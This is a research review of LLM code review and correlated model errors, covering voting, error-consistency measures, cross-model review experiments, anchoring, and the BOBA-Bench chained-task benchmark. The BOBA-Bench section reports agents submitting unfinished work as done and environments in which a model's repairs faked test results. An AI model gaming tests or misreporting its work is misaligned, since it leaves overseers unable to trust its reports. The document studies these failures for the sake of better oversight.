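Much of that improvement comes from outvoting the one bad version. The other 47 versions average about 173 failures each, not far above the 131 for groups of three. The proportion with no failures rose more modestly, from 56 percent of single versions to 68 percent of groups. The groups that failed averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419. Voting generally either removed the circle mistake or left it almost untouched, depending on whether at least two members of the group had made it.

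This test used one specification and one program from each combination, so other tasks could give quite different numbers. It also had an independent reference program. Without one, a team comparing three versions can detect disagreements but not a mistake that all three share.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered many more tasks, using 224 programming-contest problems that were neither too easy nor too hard for an earlier set of models. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages from three kinds of prompt, with five attempts each time. The models included GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, but none of the largest frontier models.

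The researchers discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests. For each pair of the remaining solutions that had failures, they compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected by chance. If one solution fails $F_i$ of $T$ tests and the other fails $F_j$, the expected overlap is

$$E_{ij} = \frac{F_i F_j}{T}.$$

The score $Z$ is the observed overlap in failures minus the overlap expected by chance, divided by the standard deviation. For example, if two solutions each fail three of ten tests, by chance they would share 0.9 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If they fail the same three tests, the score is (3 − 0.9) / 0.7 = 3.

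The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests, and about 66 percent of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. The highest possible score with ten tests is 3, so 2.04 indicates a strong correlation. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, the average rose to 3.39. Part of this rise comes from the measure itself, because each problem had about 20 edge-case tests, which raises the highest possible score to about 4.4.

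Solutions from different models differed more than repeated attempts by one model. Pairs from different models scored 0.36 lower than pairs from the same model on ordinary tests, and 0.78 lower on edge cases. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when that meant telling the models to find an unconventional solution.

Nogueira and colleagues simulated votes among three and five solutions to measure how much this correlation reduces the benefit of voting. They divided the actual gain from voting by the gain expected if failures were independent.

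| Solutions in the vote | Average reliability | Share of possible gain, same model | Share of possible gain, different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | none | none |
| 3 | 0.90 | 27% | 44% |
| 5 | 0.91 | 24% | 44% |

Reliability here is the share of cases in which the solution, or the majority, passes every test for a problem. If failures had been independent, five solutions would have reached about 0.95 instead of 0.91. The starting value of 0.88 is hard to reconcile with the paper's other counts, which suggest that only about 68 percent of the retained solutions were fully correct. Averaging by problem may explain some of the gap. The finding that mixing models helps is probably more dependable than the exact reliability figures, because all twelve models gained more from being mixed with others than from extra copies of themselves.

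Even so, no mixture beat the best model alone. GPT-OSS scored 0.98 by itself, while votes combining it with GPT-4.1-mini reached 0.97. A team would have done better to find the strongest model than to pay for several weaker ones.

The researchers also read about 650 of the partly correct programs. One problem was to find which values on a grid were connected. Its 34 partly correct solutions failed the tests in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of using overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of looking at where the values were. Counting shared test failures can therefore miss mistakes that programs have in common.

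### Correcting for chance agreement

Studies outside programming cover many more models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On the first, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On the second, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

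These percentages describe which wrong answer the models chose when both failed, but they don't measure how often both failed. That frequency matters more for code review, because a reviewer that only accepts or rejects code has only one wrong verdict to choose from.

Counting how often two models agree doesn't measure this well either, because accurate models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure called error consistency, which removes this effect. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the two models' accuracies. The share of cases in which independent models would both be right or both be wrong is

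$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share actually observed, error consistency is

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

A score of 0 means that errors coincide as often as expected from the models' accuracy alone, and a score of 1 means that they fall on exactly the same items. Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 programs and get 90 right. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 81 programs and both be wrong on 1, so their expected agreement is 0.82. If they actually agree on 94 programs, then $k$ = (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67, and they are both wrong on 7 programs instead of 1.

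Goel and colleagues extend this measure with CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), which counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to every option instead of only its final choice. For plain yes-or-no verdicts, CAPA reduces to error consistency.

Using this measure, the researchers found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They also had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

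Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors. But Nogueira and colleagues found nearly the opposite for code, where stronger models failed in more distinctive ways and weaker ones shared simple mistakes, such as algorithms too slow for large inputs. The difference may come from the kind of task or from the mix of models, since Nogueira and colleagues' contest study left out the largest frontier models. There is therefore good evidence that more capable models make more similar mistakes when answering questions, but not when writing programs.

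### A different company is no guarantee

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that asking a model from another company has limited value as a way to get a more independent opinion. On the leaderboard with 71 models, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs with similar accuracy. An increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with a rise of more than 5 points in this agreement.

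Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two answers, a task closer to review. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each got 91 to 93 percent right on 400 general comparisons. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64 percent of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected by chance. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56.

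Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation. The three frontier models were worth about 1.4 independent judges. A group of ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, was worth about 3.5. The formula measures how much separate evidence the votes contain, but it doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be.

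The table gives the average correlation between two judges' errors on the general comparisons and on 300 comparisons about safety.

| Pair of judges | General answers | Safety answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gemini models | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Frontier models from different companies | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| A frontier model and a small open model | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Two small open models | 0.20 | 0.29 |

Frontier models from different companies had errors at least as similar as those of two Gemini models. Gemini was the only model family with several frontier models in the test. Some of the correlation between models' errors arose because certain comparisons were hard for all frontier models. After the researchers adjusted for this, the average correlation among frontier models on general answers fell from about 0.47 to 0.28, still well above zero.

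A small model isn't a good second judge for a frontier model, even though their errors have a low correlation. Compared with a second frontier judge, it would remove few joint errors and leave someone with three times as many disagreements to settle. On general answers, the frontier models were wrong about 11 percent of the time and the small ones about 34 percent. With the correlations in the table, two frontier judges from different companies would both be wrong on about 5.3 percent of comparisons and disagree on about 11 percent. A frontier judge and a small one would both be wrong on about 4.8 percent and disagree on about 35 percent.

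Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) compared models on another task in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking*. The models read prepared evidence for 300 real-world claims and classified each claim as supported, refuted, disputed by conflicting evidence or impossible to decide from the evidence. The table gives the error consistency of several pairs of models.

| Pair | Error consistency |
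|---|---|
| Qwen 9B once, and a vote of five readings by the same model | 0.83 |
| Qwen 27B and Gemma 31B | 0.78 |
| Qwen 9B and Qwen 27B | 0.52 |
| Qwen 9B and Gemma 31B | 0.51 |
| Qwen 9B and Nemotron 30B | 0.28 |

The larger Qwen model's errors were much more like those of Google's Gemma than those of the smaller Qwen model. Of the 124 claims that both larger models got wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict on 115.

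The two larger models' shared strictness seems to explain much of this. One claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but didn't name the men. The 9B model accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had, while both larger models answered that there was not enough information. The prompt may have encouraged this strictness, because it asked for evidence of the whole claim and the researchers had developed it with the 9B model. They also ran every model in compressed form with its reasoning switched off, so the pattern may not hold in other setups.

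The researchers also tested a procedure in which some models proposed quotations as evidence and another model audited them. Replacing a Qwen auditor with a Gemma one did not reduce the errors that the procedure shared with a single Qwen judge. The procedure corrected the larger Qwen model most often when the smaller Qwen model was the auditor, because the smaller model reached a verdict more often. The test covered only six arrangements of models, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

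### How far this applies to code review

None of these experiments measured code review. Two of them, by Ron and colleagues and by Nogueira and colleagues, compared programs that models had written. The others compared multiple-choice answers, preferences between two texts, or verdicts on factual claims. In each case, the models worked separately on the same question. A reviewer instead sees the coder's finished answer, which may reveal the mistake or make it look reasonable. For code review, the important measure is how often the reviewer misses the faults that the coder tends to produce.

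A team can estimate how often its own models make the same mistakes by testing them on programs with known errors. For example, it could give two possible reviewers 100 programs that its coding model got wrong. If each reviewer misses the errors in 10 programs, and their mistakes are independent, about 1 program should get past both. If 6 or 7 get past both, the second reviewer is mostly repeating the first one's mistakes, even if a different company made it. The team should also include correct programs, since two strict reviewers can wrongly reject the same ones.

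## Does a second model make a better reviewer?

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured review itself in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* by having two frontier models revise each other's programs and counting how often the revision was better or worse than the draft.

### Claude and Codex revise each other's code

The two models were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and the paper calls it Codex. The models worked on 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, all newer than their training data. The experiment had six setups: each model writing alone, each reviewing its own drafts, and each reviewing the other's.

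The reviewer received the problem and the draft but couldn't run any code. It had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version, and hidden tests graded the result.

| Writer | Reviewer | Problems solved | Pass rate | Failures fixed | Successes broken | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | none | 83 | 71.6% | none | none | $0.19 |
| Codex | Codex | 98 | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | $0.31 |
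| Codex | Claude | 104 | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | $0.44 |
| Claude | none | 106 | 91.4% | none | none | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | $0.39 |
| Claude | Codex | 96 | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | $0.38 |

When Claude reviewed its own drafts, it fixed three failing programs but broke three working ones (regressions), so the pass rate stayed at 91.4 percent. A team that looked only at the pass rate would conclude that the review had changed nothing.

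Counting fixes and regressions separately also shows how much depends on the drafts. Let $a$ be the share of drafts that are correct, $f$ the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer fixes, and $b$ the share of correct drafts that it breaks. Review changes the pass rate by

$$(1-a)f - ab,$$

so it helps only if $f/b$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. Codex's drafts had 83 successes and 33 failures, so a reviewer had to fix wrong drafts at more than 2.5 times the rate at which it broke correct ones. Claude managed about 13 times. Claude's drafts had 106 successes and only 10 failures, which raised the requirement to 10.6 times, and Codex managed about 2.4.

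Even at its best, Codex would probably have done some harm when reviewing Claude's drafts. When it reviewed its own drafts, its fix rate was about 8.8 times its break rate. That ratio is high enough for Codex's drafts but not for Claude's, because a better coder leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct code to break.

The reviewer's instructions may have encouraged unnecessary changes. The reviewer had to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs, and to write out a final program even if it found nothing wrong. Jin and Chen found that models often judge correct code to be faulty. In one case Codex replaced Claude's working sorted list with a different data structure, and the new program failed. Xiang and colleagues suggest a prompt that has the reviewer write nothing until it has decided whether to intervene, but they didn't test one.

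The paper also suggests that Claude may make small repairs while Codex tends to start over, but the evidence is thin. It doesn't count rewrites, and its own table lists the repair it cites as typical of Claude as a case of Codex reviewing its own code.

At least one of Claude's 26 fixes only removed formatting marks in Codex's solution that the grading program couldn't read. The paper doesn't report how many fixes were of this kind, so some of the gain may have the same source as the gains in Aider's architect mode.

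### Which differences could be chance

Xiang and colleagues compared each pair of setups only on the problems where their results differed. Codex's review changed the outcome of 16 of Claude's programs, 13 for the worse. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2.1 percent of the time.

Six setups allow 15 such comparisons, and each additional comparison makes it more likely that at least one will look convincing by chance. Xiang and colleagues therefore adjusted the probabilities with a method that limits the expected share of false discoveries.

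| Comparison | Problems only the first solved | Problems only the second solved | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex reviewed by Claude, against Codex alone | 26 | 5 | 0.001 |
| Codex reviewed by Codex, against Codex alone | 21 | 6 | 0.022 |
| Claude reviewed by Claude, against Claude reviewed by Codex | 12 | 2 | 0.032 |
| Claude reviewed by Codex, against Claude alone | 3 | 13 | 0.046 |
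| Claude reviewed by Codex, against Codex reviewed by Claude | 5 | 13 | 0.144 |

The first four differences are significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, though the harm from Codex's review only barely so. The last comparison, between the two orders of the same pair, was not significant even before the adjustment. The experiment therefore supports using Claude to review Codex if Codex has to write the draft, but it doesn't establish that this order produces better programs than having Codex review Claude.

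### A gain that the stronger model could have supplied alone

Claude's review raised Codex's pass rate by 18 points, but the pair solved two fewer problems than Claude alone and cost almost twice as much. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) argue that results like this mix capability transfer with verification. They call it capability transfer when a strong reviewer replaces a weak coder's answer with one it would have written anyway, and they count review as verification only if the result beats the stronger model working alone.

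In Xiang and colleagues' experiments, Codex solved 15 more problems when it reviewed its own drafts and 21 more when Claude reviewed them. Having a different reviewer could therefore account for at most six of the extra problems, and some of those may be due to Claude being the better programmer.

Zhang and Shrestha tested 48 pairs drawn from 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model in a pair reviewed the other's answers, which gave 96 combinations of writer and reviewer. The reviewed answers beat the stronger model alone in only nine combinations, all in mathematics or general knowledge.

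On 832 programming tasks, having a stronger model review a weaker model's code raised the pass rate by an average of 2.7 points, but left it 3.5 points below what the stronger model achieved by itself. A weaker reviewer lowered the stronger writer's pass rate by 4.0 points. None of the 12 weaker reviewers improved the programs, and eight made them significantly worse.

The reviewers lost so much because they followed the answer they were shown, an effect called anchoring. One question asked how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. These numbers are the squares of the primes up to 31, so the answer is 11. Llama-3.1-8B stopped at 29 and counted 10. Qwen3-8B got 11 working alone, but after reading Llama's solution it copied the shorter list and answered 10, even though it had written down the correct upper limit.

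When the stronger model reviewed the weaker model's programs for tasks that only the stronger model could solve alone, it produced a correct version about 29 percent of the time. The act of reviewing did not itself cause the failures. In a mathematics test, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 254 questions that another model, Ministral-8B, got wrong. When Qwen reviewed its own answers to those questions, it kept 253 of them, but when it reviewed Ministral's answers, it reached the right answer on only 157.

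Telling the reviewer to solve the problem first didn't help, probably because its prompt already contained the other model's answer. A better method had both models answer separately, then used a small classifier to choose between the answers based on features such as each model's confidence. On code, this beat review by about four points, whichever model did the reviewing, at no greater cost. But its 0.5-point advantage over the stronger model alone could be chance, and training the classifier required tasks with known answers. A pipeline with trustworthy tests could use those tests to choose between the answers instead.

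These models were fairly small, and most runs had extended reasoning switched off. In two mathematics pairings with reasoning on, the reviewer still scored about three points lower than it did alone. It mostly stopped copying the weaker writer but still tended to follow the stronger one. The Claude and Codex result fits the same pattern with frontier models, although it comes from a single pair.

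Some evidence suggests that how much the reviewer differs from the writer matters apart from the reviewer's ability. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that a model is more likely to accept a wrong answer when its own solutions resemble those of the model that wrote it. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking themselves and most from a checker of another family. The checker only accepted or rejected answers, so it couldn't replace a good one with its own. The study also measured the gain over the writer, which doesn't show whether the checker would have done better alone.

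The same ambiguity affects GitHub's results for Rubber Duck, a critic it added to Copilot CLI, its coding agent for the terminal. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of hard problems from real repositories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a GPT-5.4 critic closed 74.7 percent of the gap between Sonnet and the more capable Opus 4.6. GitHub credits the critic's different perspective, but it gives no score for GPT-5.4 alone or for Sonnet with a second Claude model as critic. The gain could also have come from GPT-5.4 being better than Sonnet, or from having any second review.

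### Four ways for a reviewer to be independent

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tried to separate some of these effects. He distinguishes four kinds of independence:

- Context: the reviewer doesn't see the conversation that produced the work.
- Time: the reviewer makes a single pass and has no memory of an earlier review.
- Structure: the reviewer isn't subordinate to the writer, so it has less reason to defer.
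- Model: the reviewer is a different model.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It also planted five errors in each text (150 in all): a false statement, an internal contradiction, a problem in the intended setting, a fault in how the work guarded against failure or misunderstanding, and an omission.

Each text went through three rounds of each of the ten kinds of review, for a total of 900 sessions. Some reviewers received only the finished text, while others also received the original request. The table gives the average precision (the share of reported faults that matched a planted error), recall (the share of planted errors found) and F1, which is high only when both precision and recall are high.

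| Reviewer | Original request | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | no | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | no | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude, same session | yes | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
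| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude, new subagent | yes | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude, second pass in the same session | yes | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Using a different model did not by itself improve review. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. GPT-5.4 scored highest, but its lead over a fresh Claude session was not statistically significant.

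The design can't fully separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of that model's ability, because it included only one outside model at each level of ability. Every outside model also worked in a fresh session, so no test changed the model while keeping the original conversation.

### Two reviews that find different errors

A Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found more errors than two Claude reviews. In the first round, a fresh Claude review found 56 of the planted errors and a GPT-5.4 review found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85 (56.7 percent), while two fresh Claude reviews found 64 (42.7 percent). This difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. None of these reviewers saw the original request.

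Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 texts where both GPT-5.4 reviews worked, they found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82. The difference of 4.1 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3) could be due to chance. A team with access to GPT-5.4 might therefore get most of the benefit of a mixed pair by running GPT-5.4 twice.

The mixed reviewers also did not find errors independently. Together they found 85 errors, 35 of which both found. If their findings had been independent, they would have had about 24 errors in common and found 96 in total. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7 to 58.0 percent, so Cursor's idea of stacking different reviewers quickly brought diminishing returns here.

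The headline figures come from a favourable round. The three fresh Claude rounds found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Across all combinations of rounds, mixed pairs found 44.7 to 56.7 percent of the errors and Claude pairs found 30.0 to 42.7 percent. Even the worst mixed pair beat the best Claude pair, so the evidence that mixed pairs find more errors is more convincing than the estimate of how many more. However, these combinations reuse the same reviews, so they are not separate experiments.

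A higher total also doesn't reflect the work of sorting through complaints. Fresh Claude reviews reported an average of 1.4 planted errors and 3.1 other faults. The grading program counted those other faults as false alarms because Claude hadn't planted them, but some may have been real. The outside models also sometimes reported that real tools or features didn't exist, much as Akita first did with valid RubyLLM commands.

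The grading program could also err in the other direction, because it credited a reviewer for naming the right line even if the complaint about that line was wrong. It also compared keywords in Korean, although most of Claude's fresh reviews in the first round were in English. Nobody checked its grading by hand, so the number of matches with planted errors may misstate how many faults the reviewers understood.

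Code made up a third of the material, and the outside models had no advantage there. Fresh Claude sessions reached an F1 of 40.7 percent on code, compared with 37.2 percent for GPT-5.4 with the request. On the tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1 percent and the Claude sessions 24.5 percent. These differences are weak evidence because each group had only ten texts and the differences were not statistically tested, but they are a reason not to treat the 56.7 percent as a result about code review.

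Song was the only author and used Claude Code for the analysis scripts and much of the writing. He also compared mixed and same-model reviews on data from another benchmark and found a difference of 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. That benchmark used older models and a simpler task, so Song treats the comparison as neither confirming nor contradicting his result.

### Does a fresh session help by itself?

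Claude's reviews came from an earlier experiment, in which Song found that a model reviews its own work better in a new session. Reviewing code in a new session is a popular design. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes Kleene, a tool at GA technologies that starts three kinds of reviewer without showing them the conversation that produced the code. Cognition's reviewer also starts without that conversation.

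While preparing the later study, Song checked all 900 records. In one of the three rounds of same-session review, 92 percent of the reported faults appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. He couldn't confirm that the model had produced them, so he excluded that round's 30 sessions. He also removed 14 failed sessions with outside models, which had been counted as reviews that found nothing, leaving 856 records.

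The suspect round had the lowest score of the three, which made fresh sessions look better by comparison. Excluding that round cut their lead in F1 from 4.1 points to 1.5, and the lead was no longer statistically significant. The original claim rested on the first round, where fresh sessions scored 37.2 percent and same-session review scored 25.7 percent. In the second round, same-session review did better.

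In the revised version of *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), a review in a fresh session still scored higher on average than a second pass in the same session (28.6 versus 21.7 percent), though the two were level in the third round. The second pass mostly added false alarms. This is a reason not to ask for a second review in the same session as the first, but it doesn't show that the first review has to happen outside the session that produced the work.

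The remaining records of Claude's reviews also lack the raw output, so Song calls them unverified. The comparison between the same-session and fresh reviewers changed two things at once, because only the same-session reviewer could see the original request.

### What to withhold from the reviewer

Song separately tested the outside models with and without the request. Withholding the request raised F1 by 3.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and lowered it by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. He suggests that a reviewer without the request judges the work on its merits instead of checking off requirements. But he didn't test whether these differences could be due to chance, and the gain for Flash drops to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as zero.

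Withholding the request from the reviewer seems to have made code review worse. GPT-5.4's F1 score fell from 37.2 to 29.8 percent on code, though it rose from 15.4 to 25.8 percent on presentation scripts. Python code can be internally consistent and still do the wrong thing, and a reviewer that hasn't seen the request is unlikely to notice.

In a divided pipeline, the harness could withhold only the planner's specification and still give the reviewer the user's request, but neither experiment tried this. Their reviewers received either the original problem or request, or nothing at all. Kleene takes a partly similar approach by splitting the information among its reviewers. One works from the source code alone, another consults outside sources, and a third reads the project's rules.

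### A strong model reviewing a small coder

This is the usual arrangement in a divided pipeline, and the experiments suggest that the finished code will usually be better than the small coder's draft. Whether it is worth the money depends on how it compares with the strong model working alone, which teams often don't check.

In the Claude and Codex experiment, the review cost about $0.25 per problem, while Claude could write a solution from scratch for $0.23. Even if a local model had supplied the drafts for free, the pair would have cost more than Claude alone and solved fewer problems. The reviewer had to reason about the whole problem and write a complete program, so it roughly repeated the work of writing the draft.

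A reviewer may add proportionally less to total token use on a large codebase, where the coder spends most of its tokens exploring files and repairing failures and the reviewer only has to read a diff. A reviewer that returns a short list of faults also writes less than one that returns a program, but it relies on the coder to make the repairs. *Opera* (2026), which gave coding agents written notes from a critic, found that stronger agents used the notes to fix more of their failures but also broke more working solutions than weaker agents, which seldom did so.

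Anchoring is another reason to keep the strong model's judgement separate from the draft. For a difficult function, the strong model could write its own version or tests before it sees the small coder's code. This takes more work than an ordinary review, so it makes sense only for the parts where a fault would do serious damage.

### A small model reviewing a strong planner

Having a weaker local model review a stronger model's work costs almost nothing per call, but it can make the results worse. If a planner is right 95 times in 100, a reviewer that rewrites its plans improves accuracy only if it fixes wrong plans at more than 19 times the rate at which it damages good ones. Zhang and Shrestha's weaker reviewers fell far short of that ratio on code. In the worst case, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters lowered the pass rate of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model by 12 points.

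A small reviewer is safer if it can comment but not edit. GitHub's Rubber Duck applies this restriction to reviewers of any size. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the critic can read the code but can't change it, and the main agent decides what to do with its advice. In May, GitHub (2026) extended the tool so that Claude can criticise GPT's work as well as GPT criticising Claude's. Preventing the reviewer from editing gives only partial protection, since the main agent may still accept a bad suggestion, as the stronger agents in *Opera* sometimes did.

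GitHub expects criticism to help most just after the planning stage, when a wrong decision is still easy to change, but it hasn't published separate scores for reviews of plans and reviews of code. None of these experiments measured how well a small model finds faults in a frontier model's plan.

A small coding model can still help improve the plan, because it is the one that has to follow it. Before writing any code, it could restate each step or work through an example. If it interprets "remove all duplicates" as "keep one copy of each" when the planner meant to delete every copy, the planner can correct the wording. The small model doesn't have to be a good judge of the plan, because the planner only needs to see how it interprets the steps.

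## Agents left without an outside check: BOBA-Bench

A fault that gets past review can also damage the work that follows. If an agent builds refunds on the shop's faulty returns rule, the refunds will be wrong too. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured the size of this effect when only the agent checks its own work.

BOBA-Bench gives a coding agent 20 requests in a row on the same project, without a separate planner or reviewer. For each request, the agent reads a written specification, changes the code, runs any tests it chooses and submits. The next request starts in a fresh conversation, with the code as the agent left it.

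After every submission, a grader runs hidden tests, and the agent never learns the results. If the tests for the request fail, the agent has reported unfinished work as done, which Cuadron and Gupta call a silent miss. If a previously passing test now fails, the submission has caused a regression.

### Specifications written from the tests

The benchmark has 280 of these chains, taken from 140 open-source Python projects. Cuadron and Gupta divided each project's history into steps in which the developers changed both code and tests. They kept a step only if its new tests failed before the developers' change and passed after it.

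A model, usually a version of Claude Opus, then turned each step's tests into a specification. It also had the developers' commit messages and any linked bug reports, but not their code. It was told to describe exactly the behaviour the tests required, without mentioning the tests. Unlike the tests in the returns example, these tests existed before the specification, so they don't repeat its mistakes. Passing them still shows only that code conforms to the specification, and doesn't count as validation.

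The main danger was that a specification would leave out something the tests demanded, because an agent would then fail even if it followed the specification. Cuadron and Gupta looked for such gaps in two steps. First, Claude Opus 4.8 tried to satisfy each candidate specification eight times without seeing the tests, and GPT-5.6 tried eight times where Opus had failed. Then, for specifications that neither solved, two models compared the text with the tests and looked for missing behaviour. The researchers had 294 of the flagged specifications rewritten and kept the others that seemed hard but fair. Opus and GPT-5.6 had solved 78 percent of the specifications in the final set.

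Next, three models from different companies read each specification alongside its hidden tests, and all three had to accept the same wording. They accepted about 75 percent of the specifications at once. In the rest, they reported 8,539 omissions, and other models rewrote each specification until all three reviewers accepted it or the researchers dropped it.

Some gaps between the specifications and the tests remained. After the agents had run, Cuadron and Gupta removed 14 chains in which a hidden test depended on how the developers had written an earlier step. Later, models examined all 4,787 failed requests from the agents' first attempts and attributed 795 of them, about one in six, to a test that was stricter than the specification or contradicted it. The models' labels are rough, and no person has yet reviewed the specifications.

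An audit also found faked test results in some of the project environments that GPT-5.6 had repaired so that their tests would run. For example, a passing result was changed to a failure so that a test seemed to have failed before the developers' change. These environments had still passed the check on repairs, which required only that the developers' code pass the tests and which ran inside the repaired environment. Cuadron and Gupta dropped all 32 flagged environments and moved the grader to a separate container.

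### From 95 percent to 51

Ten models attempted every chain eight times. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes all its hidden tests, even if the agent made mistakes and repaired them later.

| Model | Chains completed | Chains completed with no failure on the way | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 80.8% |
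| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 75.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 73.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 66.2% |

The average is 51 percent, but Cuadron and Gupta report that the same agents complete 95 percent of requests taken one at a time and 66 to 84 percent of requests within chains.

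Much of the drop from 95 percent is simple multiplication. If an agent has a 95 percent chance of completing each request and no mistake affects later work, the chance of completing 20 in a row is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

The agents got through just under 40 percent of chains without a failure, close to that prediction. They also repaired some early mistakes before the end, which raised the average to 51 percent. A low score on chains therefore doesn't by itself show that mistakes make later requests harder.

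The figures for requests within chains are also low because the grader counts a request as incomplete if tests from an earlier miss still fail. An agent that misses request 3, never repairs it and does everything else correctly gets credit for only two requests out of 20. Across the ten models, about 26 percent of requests were incomplete. The agents made a new mistake in only about 9 percent of requests, and the other 17 percent were incomplete because an earlier mistake was still unrepaired.

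Different models also tended to fail in the same places. On the first attempt, all ten models completed the same 46 chains, and none completed another 44. If the models had failed independently, we would expect fewer than one chain in each group. When two models both failed in a chain, their first failure came at the same request 45 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent by chance. Hard requests or faulty specifications could cause this, but in either case switching models would often not have prevented the failure.

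Most of the projects are small, and half had no more than 424 lines of code when their first chain began. Nearly all the code is older than the models' training cutoffs, and three Claude models, including Opus 5.5, could reproduce 14 to 19 percent of sampled changes almost word for word. The models did not complete measurably more chains in the projects they had memorised, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an advantage.

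### The same request on different code

To find out whether earlier mistakes do harm, Cuadron and Gupta had agents attempt later requests starting from different versions of the code. They first compared the developers' code with code that agents had written by retrying each earlier request until it passed every hidden test. Across eleven models, success on the next request was on average only one point lower on the agent-written code, and no model lost more than 3.6 points.

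This comparison left out the hardest material, because for each model between 40 and 64 of the 140 projects never reached a verified state that the researchers could use. Success on the developers' code averaged 94.5 percent, close to the 95 percent reported for single requests, but it would probably be lower across all 140 projects.

In the second comparison, agents continued from code that contained a silent miss. The researchers counted only failures of the next request's own tests, so the old mistake could not count twice. The table shows how often three of the models failed the next request.

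| Code beneath the next request | Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own verified code | 3.8% | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| The agent's own code with a silent miss | 21.8% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| The developers' code, for the requests that had followed a miss | 13.1% | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| The agent's code after a warning and a successful repair | 5.7% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
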